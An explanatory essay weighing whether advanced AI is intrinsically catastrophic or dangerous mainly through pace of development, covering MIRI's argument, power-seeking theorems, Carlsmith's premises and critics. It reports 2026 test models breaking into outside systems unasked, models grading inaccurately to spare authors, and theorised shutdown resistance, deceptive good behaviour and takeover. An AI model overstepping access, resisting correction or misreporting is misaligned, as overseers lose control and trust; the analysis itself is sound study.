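# Is AI intrinsically catastrophic? The technology, the pace of change, and the benefits in medicine, science and logistics

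## What it means to call AI intrinsically catastrophic

In the debate over AI safety, the *intrinsic claim* is that AI above some level of capability is very likely to cause a catastrophe, however slowly companies build it and however well people supervise it. The competing *pace claim* is that the danger comes mainly from AI changing society faster than people and institutions can learn to check it, and that the same technology would be much safer if it came more slowly. "Catastrophe" covers human extinction, permanent loss of human control, and mass death, which don't always occur together. For example, an engineered plague could kill billions but leave the survivors in charge of their own affairs. People could also stay healthy but permanently lose control to machines they had no means of switching off.

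The systems at issue are mostly *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of these corrections, developers train the model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose the data and the scoring but don't write the model's behaviour line by line, so they run tests to find out how it behaves.

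An *agent* is an AI system that carries out many-step tasks by using tools, with little human direction. The model produces a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model then produces the next command. The agent can do a great deal between human checks. *Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and society intend. It is a separate problem because training rewards whatever scores well, which may differ from what anyone intended.

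Under the pace claim, risk grows when social complexity rises faster than oversight capacity. *Social complexity* is the number and variety of actors, roles, rules and interactions on which a society depends. A million AI agents that write code and place orders would add to it. *Oversight capacity* is how much people and institutions can check, understand and correct in a given time.

### Three readings of "intrinsic"

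Arguments about AI often shift between different meanings of "AI". If the term covers every AI system, calling AI intrinsically catastrophic would mean that all of them are dangerous, which hardly anyone believes. *Narrow AI*, a system built for one kind of task such as predicting protein structures, does not plan or act on its own. It may be *dual use*, meaning that the same capability can be used for good or harm, but the harm then requires a person who intends it.

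The serious version of the claim applies only to AI above some level of capability, roughly the point at which a system can plan better than the people supervising it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, has defended this version for years. Part of its argument is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to survive, gain resources and avoid being changed.

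In this version, "however well people supervise it" has to mean any oversight that people could realistically achieve while still building and using the system. It cannot include perfect supervision, because a perfect supervisor would foresee the catastrophe and refuse to run the machine. Similarly, someone who thinks that fifty more years of research would make superhuman AI safe is making a claim about pace, with a very slow pace in mind, rather than the intrinsic claim.

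The claim that AI is dangerous under any realistic politics and market differs from the claim that it is intrinsically catastrophic, because it attributes the danger to firms, investors and weak law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and calls this "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". A pessimist could add that no government will ever stop such a race, but Karpf thinks that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what the market rewards. The political argument may be just as grim in practice as the intrinsic claim, but it allows different remedies. Better liability law or a treaty on testing could make the same AI system safer, whereas on the intrinsic claim such measures would help only by keeping anyone from building it.

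Older technologies illustrate the difference. An atomic bomb is built to cause harm, and one that works perfectly destroys its target. A nuclear reactor also releases energy by splitting atoms, but whether it hurts anyone depends on its design and operation. The Chernobyl disaster happened in 1986 because the reactor's design was unstable and its crew had switched off safety systems. Many other reactors have run for decades without a disaster. Electricity kills people through shocks and fires, and it powers arms factories as well as hospitals. But no single electrical fault threatens humanity, and fuses and wiring codes have made electricity steadily safer.

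Frontier AI differs from a bomb in that its developers do not want the catastrophe. According to the pace claim, it resembles a reactor programme that expands faster than anyone can train inspectors. According to the intrinsic claim, it resembles a type of reactor that has no stable design and runs out of control above a certain size, whatever the crew does. People who expect society to absorb AI as it absorbed earlier inventions are comparing it to something like electricity.

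*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and fifty years of computing all at once. Like nuclear technology, AI has both civilian and military uses, and its failures can be irreversible. The main difference is that AI spreads more easily, because anyone can copy a model cheaply once its weights are out, while fission requires rare materials and complex plant. Makrehchi finds some reassurance in the fact that societies eventually learned to govern every earlier shock, from the printing press to nuclear weapons, though he allows that AI's worst cases might break the pattern. This history is weaker evidence than it seems, because only a civilisation that has survived its inventions can look back on them, and none of those earlier inventions could make plans.

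### A test for telling the claims apart

To call AI intrinsically catastrophic is to claim that, above some threshold of capability, the probability of catastrophe stays high at every pace of development and level of oversight that people could achieve. The pace claim is that, at the same capability, the probability falls a long way if AI gets there more slowly or works under more oversight. Analogies cannot decide between these claims, but they suggest a test, which is to hold capability fixed and see whether the risk changes as pace and oversight vary.

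Two worlds could develop the same AI model, one in two years and the other in twenty. In the slower world, people use the extra time to build tools for looking inside models, train inspectors and write laws. If AI is intrinsically catastrophic, both worlds face much the same odds of catastrophe, but if the danger comes from the pace of change, the slower world is far safer.

"Pace" refers both to how fast AI capability grows in the laboratory and to how fast it changes the world outside. *Recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same, would speed up the growth of capability. A *bottleneck*, a slow step such as a clinical trial, can delay the effects even while capability grows quickly. *Pacing*, the policy that several AI executives came to favour in 2026, means limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow without stopping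 development.

People can look for evidence of each claim without waiting for a catastrophe. If the danger is intrinsic, the same bad tendencies should appear in models from different developers who use different methods, and should get worse as capability rises. Careful training might hide or delay these tendencies, but careful developers should not end up much better off than careless ones. If the danger lies in the pace of change, a given model should do far less harm under close supervision than under loose supervision, and problems should be concentrated where companies release systems faster than anyone checks them. Makrehchi proposes a similar test, in which AI remains governable if audits, incident reports and red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers looking for faults) reliably reduce harm, but may not be if harm grows faster than oversight.

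Nobody can run the test on the systems that matter most, because the intrinsic claim concerns systems more capable than any now in use. Defenders of the claim can accept every reassuring result from today's models and deny that it applies to more capable systems. Pace and oversight are also hard to vary separately, since slower development gives oversight time to improve. Both claims could also be partly right, because supervision might reduce risk up to some level of capability and then stop working. The pace claim would then hold below that level and the intrinsic claim above it.

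### From Wiener to September 2026

The dispute is older than most of the technology. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued the concern more fully in *Science* on 6 May 1960.

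*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a checkers program that reviewed its earlier games between matches and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as pieces gained or lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people might in principle understand any machine they build, but argued that they could understand it too late, long after it had finished its task. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier.

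Both modern claims have roots in this article. The pace claim resembles Wiener's view that man and machine operate on different time scales and do not work together well, although he was mainly thinking of how fast a machine runs, not how fast it is developed. A machine that took fifty years to develop may still run too fast for its operators. He turned to the speed of development only near the end, where he rejected as naive the assumption that rushing to use new powers is always better. Other passages are closer to the intrinsic claim. He wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be certain beforehand that the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire". He also compared the intelligent machine to a clever slave, writing that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

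Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote (Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still called the later fears largely unjustified and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings".

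Samuel was right that people decide what to build and what to reward, but the rest of his reply is less convincing now. Even his own program learned the weights it used to play, and the developers of a frontier model specify far less of its behaviour than Samuel did of his program's. They set a scoring rule, and the model can satisfy it in ways they don't expect.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations, and Meta reported a similar case in August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that by the end of July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development. Jacob Coxon, the researcher in that headline, left Anthropic in early September and accused both it and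 OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals keep companies building. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast hours before Coxon's post.

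Berkowitz (2026) reported on 12 September, in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then called for an immediate slowdown. Amodei warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development but accepted that some regulation was necessary. Karpf was warier of Amodei, noting that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

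Few of these warnings amount to the intrinsic claim. A 10 percent risk in a decade is alarming, but it is far from "very likely". Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) makes the pace claim, asking for slower growth in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". His earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* also fits that claim, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Amodei rejects the intrinsic claim outright. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) calls the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) holds that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI.

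The break-ins fit either claim. Marks stressed that nobody had asked the models to break in, which suggests a tendency in the models. Veiga reports that some observers replied that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, which suggests a failure of oversight. Deciding between the two claims would require knowing what the same models do with the guardrails on.

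### How often people make each argument

Both claims are common among people who fear AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview podcast, said about AI's risks. The September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and the chains of premises behind them, and another model merged the results. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

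Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues then grouped the chains by the mechanism they relied on. These were the most frequent on the pessimistic side, with the claim each comes closest to (the labels "intrinsic" and "pace" are not the study's own):

| Mechanism | Chains | Speakers | Closest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | 14 | 12 | Intrinsic |
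| Runaway technology outpaces human control | 11 | 10 | Pace |
| Self-improving AI escapes human control | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Rapid AI progress outpaces safety and foresight | 9 | 9 | Pace |

The argument from self-improvement could go in either row because it combines a property of the technology with a pace of change that human supervisors can't match. "Runaway technology" also includes biotechnology and nanotechnology. Seven speakers made the political argument, fearing that a few organisations or states would use concentrated AI power for authoritarian control. One host chose all the speakers, so the counts show that both claims are widely used among prominent pessimists but don't establish which is correct.

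The study is more informative about where the two sides disagree. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones and traced each conflict to its root. About 40 percent of the roots were disagreements about what causes what, 26 percent were about forecasts, 19 percent about facts and 11 percent about values. One pair is the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on the current state of the technology. Their root disagreements are about whether capability will increase gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could recover from a failure. Gradual progress would not by itself resolve Yampolskiy's objection, because he also argues that a system able to rewrite itself can always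 store parts of its code somewhere else, so no guarantee about its behaviour would last.

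## The argument that the danger lies in the technology itself

The most developed case that AI is intrinsically catastrophic comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. *The Problem*, a shorter MIRI essay from earlier that year, makes a similar case. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively and soon.

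The argument is that companies will build superintelligent systems that pursue long-term goals, and that training will give these systems goals nobody intended. Almost any such goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without human interference. Tests won't reveal the problem in time, because a system clever enough to win a conflict is also clever enough to behave well until it can win. The argument doesn't require a conscious or hostile machine, or a reckless builder. MIRI expects the same result whether the builder is a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship, and in that sense it places the danger in the technology.

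### How training could produce unintended goals

MIRI says a system has a "goal" if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has anything like desires. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense, because it plays to win in every position and finds a new plan whenever its opponent blocks the old one. MIRI expects AI systems to become more like Stockfish as they take on longer tasks, since a long project in an unpredictable world needs a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles. Companies are building such systems because they are useful.

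It is difficult to control which goal an AI system ends up with, because training selects for behaviour that scores well, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. MIRI distinguishes *outer alignment*, choosing the right goal for a system, from *inner alignment*, getting any chosen goal into it at all, and considers the inner problem more basic. Its main analogy is evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat instead of a wish to maximise their descendants. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

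There are small examples of both problems in AI. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When it moved to a setting with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests, because it had learned the wrong goal from a reasonable reward. Another agent was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head, which is what the badly chosen reward encouraged.

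Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they will become catastrophic. Most of the examples involve very simple systems, and a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make crude misunderstandings. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the old idea that a machine would follow instructions literally because it can't tell what people mean. It is weaker evidence about how a model will act because, as MIRI points out, a system can pass an ethics test without having the values the test describes. For example, the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 could presumably have explained why doing so was wrong.

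Bostrom (2012) argues that a sufficiently intelligent system would not necessarily work out for itself which goals are worth having. His *orthogonality thesis* holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, in which more or less every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, from a weak version, in which each pairing is possible in some environment. The paper offers counterexamples only to the strong version, and the weak version is enough to show that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Neither version gives any reason to think that bad goals are likely, so that part of MIRI's case depends entirely on its claims about training.

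### Why most goals favour survival and resources

Bostrom also set out the thesis of instrumental convergence, which MIRI illustrates with a system whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall. Switching the system off or giving it a new goal would also keep the ball from reaching the top. A system that plans well enough will therefore tend to prevent all of these, even without an instinct for self-preservation.

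MIRI describes several ways a superintelligence could cause human extinction. It could use the air, water, sunlight and land people depend on for its own projects. It could remove people because they might build a second superintelligence with different goals. Or its machinery could copy itself so quickly that waste heat and pollution made the Earth uninhabitable within months. Some economists suggest that even a far superior party gains from trade with a weaker one, but MIRI answers that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars.

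Philosophers dispute parts of the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality, or choosing effective means to one's ends, does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, a superintelligence might let people correct its goals, although it would still have reasons to gather resources and stay switched on in the meantime. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the usual scenarios assume a single goal that determines everything else. A language model, by contrast, picks its answers partly by chance from the plausible ways to continue a conversation, guided by the whole conversation so far.

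This second objection fits a chatbot better than an agent. Developers train agents by trial and error to finish long tasks, and MIRI observed that OpenAI's o1, an early model with more long-term planning, was already more tenacious than its predecessors. At least one critic has softened on this point. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objected that Yudkowsky and Soares never showed that a capable AI must come to want things, but its author later added a note about an Anthropic experiment in which models graded transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time when a negative grade would supposedly lead to punishment for the transcript's author, and 3 percent of the time when a positive grade would. They had no memory of the earlier round, so something in them consistently favoured sparing the author over grading accurately. Although this preference is far from a plan to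 seize power, nobody had asked the models for it.

### Why testing might not be enough

Engineers usually make new technology safe by letting it fail on a small scale and fixing what went wrong. MIRI argues that this breaks down for a system smarter than its overseers, because nobody can test how it behaves when it has a real chance to take control without giving it that chance. MIRI compares the usual tests to judging whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Even people of modest ability can figure out that they should behave until the stakes are real.

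Training might make matters worse, because developers who reject every version of a model whose reasoning looks dangerous may end up with models whose dangerous reasoning is harder to see. MIRI allows that a good theory of intelligence might one day let developers use a system's behavior in training to predict how it will behave when it could really take over. But people could fully test such a theory only once, on a superintelligence with that ability.

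A failure at that point would be hard to contain. MIRI pictures superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, completing about two hundred years of thought each week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to rely on careful planning and simulation, as the designers of space probes do.

### A theorem about seeking power

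Early arguments for instrumental convergence relied mostly on examples and intuition, although Soares and a co-author offered a theorem in 2015. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) introduced the mathematical model that most later theorems use. In this model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a *reward function* gives each state a number. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the agent's reward.

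Suppose, as a toy example, that an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to one ending, in which somebody has switched the agent off. The right door leads to three endings, and the agent can pick any of them. Each ending's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero and each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward. An optimal agent therefore goes right 3 times in 4. With 99 endings on the right, it would go right 99 times in 100. The agent usually avoids being switched off because another ending usually has a higher reward, not because it fears being switched off.

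The theorem does not depend on rewards being random. For example, if a reward function gives the four endings 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, those points can be arranged in 24 ways. The top score is behind the left door in 6 of them and behind the right door in 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Roughly, if the long-run outcomes behind one choice include a copy of those behind another, then for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as the smaller. The theorem also requires that neither set shares any states with the agent's remaining long-run outcomes. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, so most ways of scoring the game would make it best to stay alive.

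Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being switched off for good has a power of 1/2, while a state that lets the agent settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3.

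Even on this definition, seeking more power is not always the best move. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) constructs a small environment in which the move that leads to more power is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, against 2/3 for the alternative. This can happen because power measures the agent's average prospects, and a few very good outcomes can raise that average without making the move best in most cases.

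Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal agents would "generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense, and wrote that nobody yet formally understood when power-seeking agents disempower others. Their results cover optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Real AI systems are seldom optimal and observe only part of their surroundings.

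### Whether trained goals resemble random ones

The obvious objection is that developers don't choose an agent's goals at random. If they reward an agent for going through the left door, a perfectly trained agent goes left, even though 18 of the 24 arrangements would have sent it right. Thorstad makes this point against the theorem, which describes what would happen if an agent's values were rearranged, whereas the agent acts on the values it has. *Counting Arguments and AI* applies similar reasoning to a phone's autocorrect. There are far more wrong corrections than right ones, yet autocorrect does much better than chance because it doesn't pick corrections at random.

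Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the logic of the theorem, most reward functions would now send the agent to Dreamland. Similarly, in the example of the two doors, if someone splits the shutdown ending into nine slightly different ones, the best of the twelve endings is behind the left door 3 times in 4. Either the danger has an absurdly easy solution or the number of endings is a poor guide to what an agent will do. A defender can reasonably answer that an agent with a real job earns its reward from events outside the machine, and a switched-off agent can't affect those events however finely one divides the ways of being off. But this answer relies on knowing something about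 the agent's goals, which the counting was supposed to make unnecessary.

The usual reply to the objection is that random goals represent ignorance. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses randomly generated preferences to describe an agent whose final goals nobody knows. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, also spreads probability over an agent's possible desires, and challenges anyone who dislikes this to propose a better distribution. His results only partly support the pessimists. Even with random desires, a rational agent leans towards keeping its options open, but it also has other leanings, and Gallow has no idea which would prevail in a given decision. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity might close off options by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with.

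People do know something about what training does, however. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but answer that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Developers reward models for being helpful and honest, which should make the models' goals better than random. But they also reward agents for finishing difficult tasks despite obstacles, which could make agents more likely to seek resources and access than they would be with random goals.

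The larger gap is between seeking some power and seeking all of it. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. MIRI's argument needs the third and strongest claim. To support it, MIRI has to show that training will leave out or badly weaken the values that restrain most people, and the theorem doesn't help show that.

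### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument into steps in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and gave each one a probability. The table shows his figures for the period up to 2070, using Thorstad's shortened versions of the premises. The rough classification in the last column is not Carlsmith's.

| Premise | Probability | What it mainly concerns |
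|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable | 65% | Technology |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Incentives |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Technology, partly deployment |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | Technology and deployment |
| The problem grows until all of humanity is disempowered | 40% | Technology and society's response |
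| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Values |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all the premises are true, which is about 5 percent. If alignment is hard, the agents that companies deploy are also more likely to seek power, so treating the premises as unrelated would give too low a total. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

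The intrinsic claim is about what happens once AI above some level exists, so a fairer comparison leaves out the first two premises. The probabilities of the remaining four multiply to about 10 percent. To reach MIRI's 90 percent, they would have to average about 97 percent each. Much of the disagreement between Carlsmith's report and MIRI is therefore about how hard alignment is and whether a failure would spread to all of humanity.

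Both of those steps depend partly on what people do. Alignment is "much harder" only relative to the methods available at the time, and more years of research could improve them. If research halved the probability that alignment is much harder, the total probability would also halve. A misaligned agent can seek power over people only if somebody gives it access to money, computers or weapons, or fails to prevent that access. Whether a local failure becomes a global one depends on how quickly people notice it and what they can still switch off. Only the first premise is about technology alone, and it doesn't describe a danger. In Carlsmith's framework, the technology can create a hazard, but the size of the risk depends on pace and oversight.

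The argument in the table also ends at disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, while MIRI's ends at extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction needs a separate explanation, because people live in many places and some could adapt even to a global disaster. An argument for extinction has to show why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. MIRI attempts this with its account of resource use and runaway machinery, but that account assumes a system already powerful enough to remake the planet.

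### MacAskill's criticism and the replies

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, wrote one of the most widely discussed criticisms of the book. He objected first to the comparison with evolution. AI developers are trying to produce models that behave well in unfamiliar situations, whereas natural selection had no aim of producing creatures that would keep maximising their descendants in new surroundings. Developers can also test a model in a very wide range of situations, including ones designed to bring out bad behaviour. They can shape a single model in detail throughout training, look inside it to a limited extent, and train it away from any general tendency to gain power, which evolution strongly rewarded. On this view, training is more like dog breeding, which has produced friendly dogs, than like natural selection.

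Defenders of the book answered that the evolutionary comparison was only meant to illustrate that the link between training and goals is complicated. The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the claim that some of the complications will appear late, after a system has reflected on its goals, modified itself or built its own successors. Developers can't correct a fault they haven't yet seen. They also can't test the most important situation, in which the system has a real opportunity to take over. Dog breeders didn't face this problem because their dogs never became cleverer than they were.

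This reply describes the argument's structure fairly, but it makes the argument depend on the claim about late complications, for which there is much less evidence. Lawfare's review finds the book's thesis unproven for related reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

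The disagreement depends mainly on that last question. If capability jumps suddenly, people go straight from systems they can control to one they can't, and what they learned earlier may be useless. If it grows in steps, they will see unintended behaviour in many systems too weak to overpower them, and can use each system to help supervise the next. A critic commenting under *Contra Collier on IABIED* argues that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a radical break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it, and notes that the AI in its fictional example becomes able and inclined to escape more or less overnight. Yudkowsky and Soares believe their argument works without such a break. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a mostly sympathetic review, predicts that just before superintelligence, AI will be much more powerful than it is today and researchers will be used to their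 systems doing unintended harm.

In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger, the main author of MIRI's essay, wrote that MIRI considers present-day alignment work relevant but insufficient. MacAskill clarified his position in the comments, asking how anyone could be so confident that the work is insufficient, given that future researchers will have help from AI systems close to human ability and could gain time by restricting what those systems can do. Another commenter asked why anyone should be confident that the work will be sufficient. With human survival at stake, this is a strong argument for caution. Doubt about whether a safety method will work supports a substantial probability of catastrophe, but a probability above 90 percent needs positive evidence that the method will fail.

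MacAskill himself thinks that the risk of takeover is high but not extremely high, and that people should pursue many partial remedies at once. He would like society to have the option of slowing AI down. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years' worth of progress will happen in one year, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of a much larger acceleration. He thinks that how such an acceleration happens, and how people govern it, matters far more than when it happens. His view is close to the pace claim, although he is unsure whether slowing development now would help or harm.

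### The evidence up to the end of 2025

Other critics object to the argument's lack of evidence rather than its logic. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. They have an interest here, since their critics say that their own work will destroy the world. El Louadi, in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), compared the argument with the record from 2023 to 2025 and found no sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resists correction. El Louadi concluded that fear of extinction mainly distracts people from job losses, surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

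A year later, parts of this are out of date. El Louadi described the models of the time as "narrow, statistically trained artefacts" and wrote that people had conceived every major advance in their design. In 2026, general-purpose models proved famous open theorems in mathematics, and at the leading companies they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research. People still direct and review the work, so this is not yet the closed loop that the mathematician I. J. Good imagined in 1965, in which machines redesign themselves without human help. But AI now contributes something of its own to AI progress. The finding that no model had shown strategic awareness of its own also looks out of date, because models under test planned and carried out break-ins that nobody had requested.

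Some of the paper's evidence was weak even in 2025. El Louadi contrasted a rise in yearly research spending, from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but by then the best models were close to full marks, so their scores could hardly keep rising at the earlier rate. El Louadi also wrote that rates of catastrophic failure had fallen by orders of magnitude every year, but cited no measurements.

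It is still true that nobody has observed lethal misalignment that resists correction. This is evidence about current models, which people have so far been able to retrain, restrict or switch off, but it is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. MIRI predicts that the fatal failure will happen once, in a system more capable than any now in use, so we would expect no earlier cases whether MIRI is right or wrong. El Louadi acknowledged that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration. But the record does not support MIRI's prediction either, because that prediction is consistent with any record short of extinction.

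### How far the argument supports the intrinsic claim

Despite the book's title, MIRI does not quite claim that AI is intrinsically catastrophic. Its thesis is about a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", a phrase *Counting Arguments and AI* quotes from the book. MIRI expects that ways to build AI without the present defects exist "in principle", and wants a worldwide halt until people can align a superintelligence, which it says could take several generations of researchers. So the pace of development matters a great deal even on MIRI's account. Its pessimism about this decade combines a technical judgement, that present methods can't control a superintelligence, with a political one, that the world won't wait for better methods.

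The premises also differ in how much they depend on pace. Developers cannot choose or inspect a model's goals with present methods, but research could change that. The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence would hold at any pace. However, the orthogonality thesis establishes only that a dangerous superintelligence is possible. Sienicki and Sienicki treat instrumental convergence as conditional, and the theorem and its critics support this view. Whether an agent gains from power depends on its objective and the constraints around it, both of which designers can influence.

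The premise about testing comes closest to an intrinsic danger. However slowly people proceed, some system will eventually be the first that could take control if it tried, and no earlier test can fully reproduce that situation. Extra time can reduce this problem but not remove it. If each new system is only slightly more capable than existing ones that people understand well, the remaining uncertainty is far smaller than if capability jumps within months. Space probes also have to work the first time, and many do because engineers can reliably predict their behavior from theory. No comparable theory exists for AI systems, but MIRI has not shown that one is impossible.

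*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) makes another argument from the technology, one that does not involve machines escaping control. It holds that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, because it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. Successful alignment would not remove this danger, and Nielsen warns that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. An obedient superintelligence could help someone design a plague as readily as a vaccine. This danger grows with capability, but people would have to use the technology to cause the harm, and its likelihood depends on who has access and whether defences such as vaccines are ready in time.

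These arguments support a conditional version of the claim. If companies use something like present methods to build agents much more capable than their overseers, the technology itself gives good reason to expect some attempts to gain power and resist correction, even if the developer is careful. This makes catastrophe a serious possibility. Whether it is very likely depends on the pace of development and the form of oversight, in particular on how much people learn before they build such a system and how much power they give it.

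## Whether dangerous behaviour depends on how models are built

Amodei argued in November 2026 that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If AI above some level of capability were intrinsically catastrophic, careful developers would be little better off than careless ones, but he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

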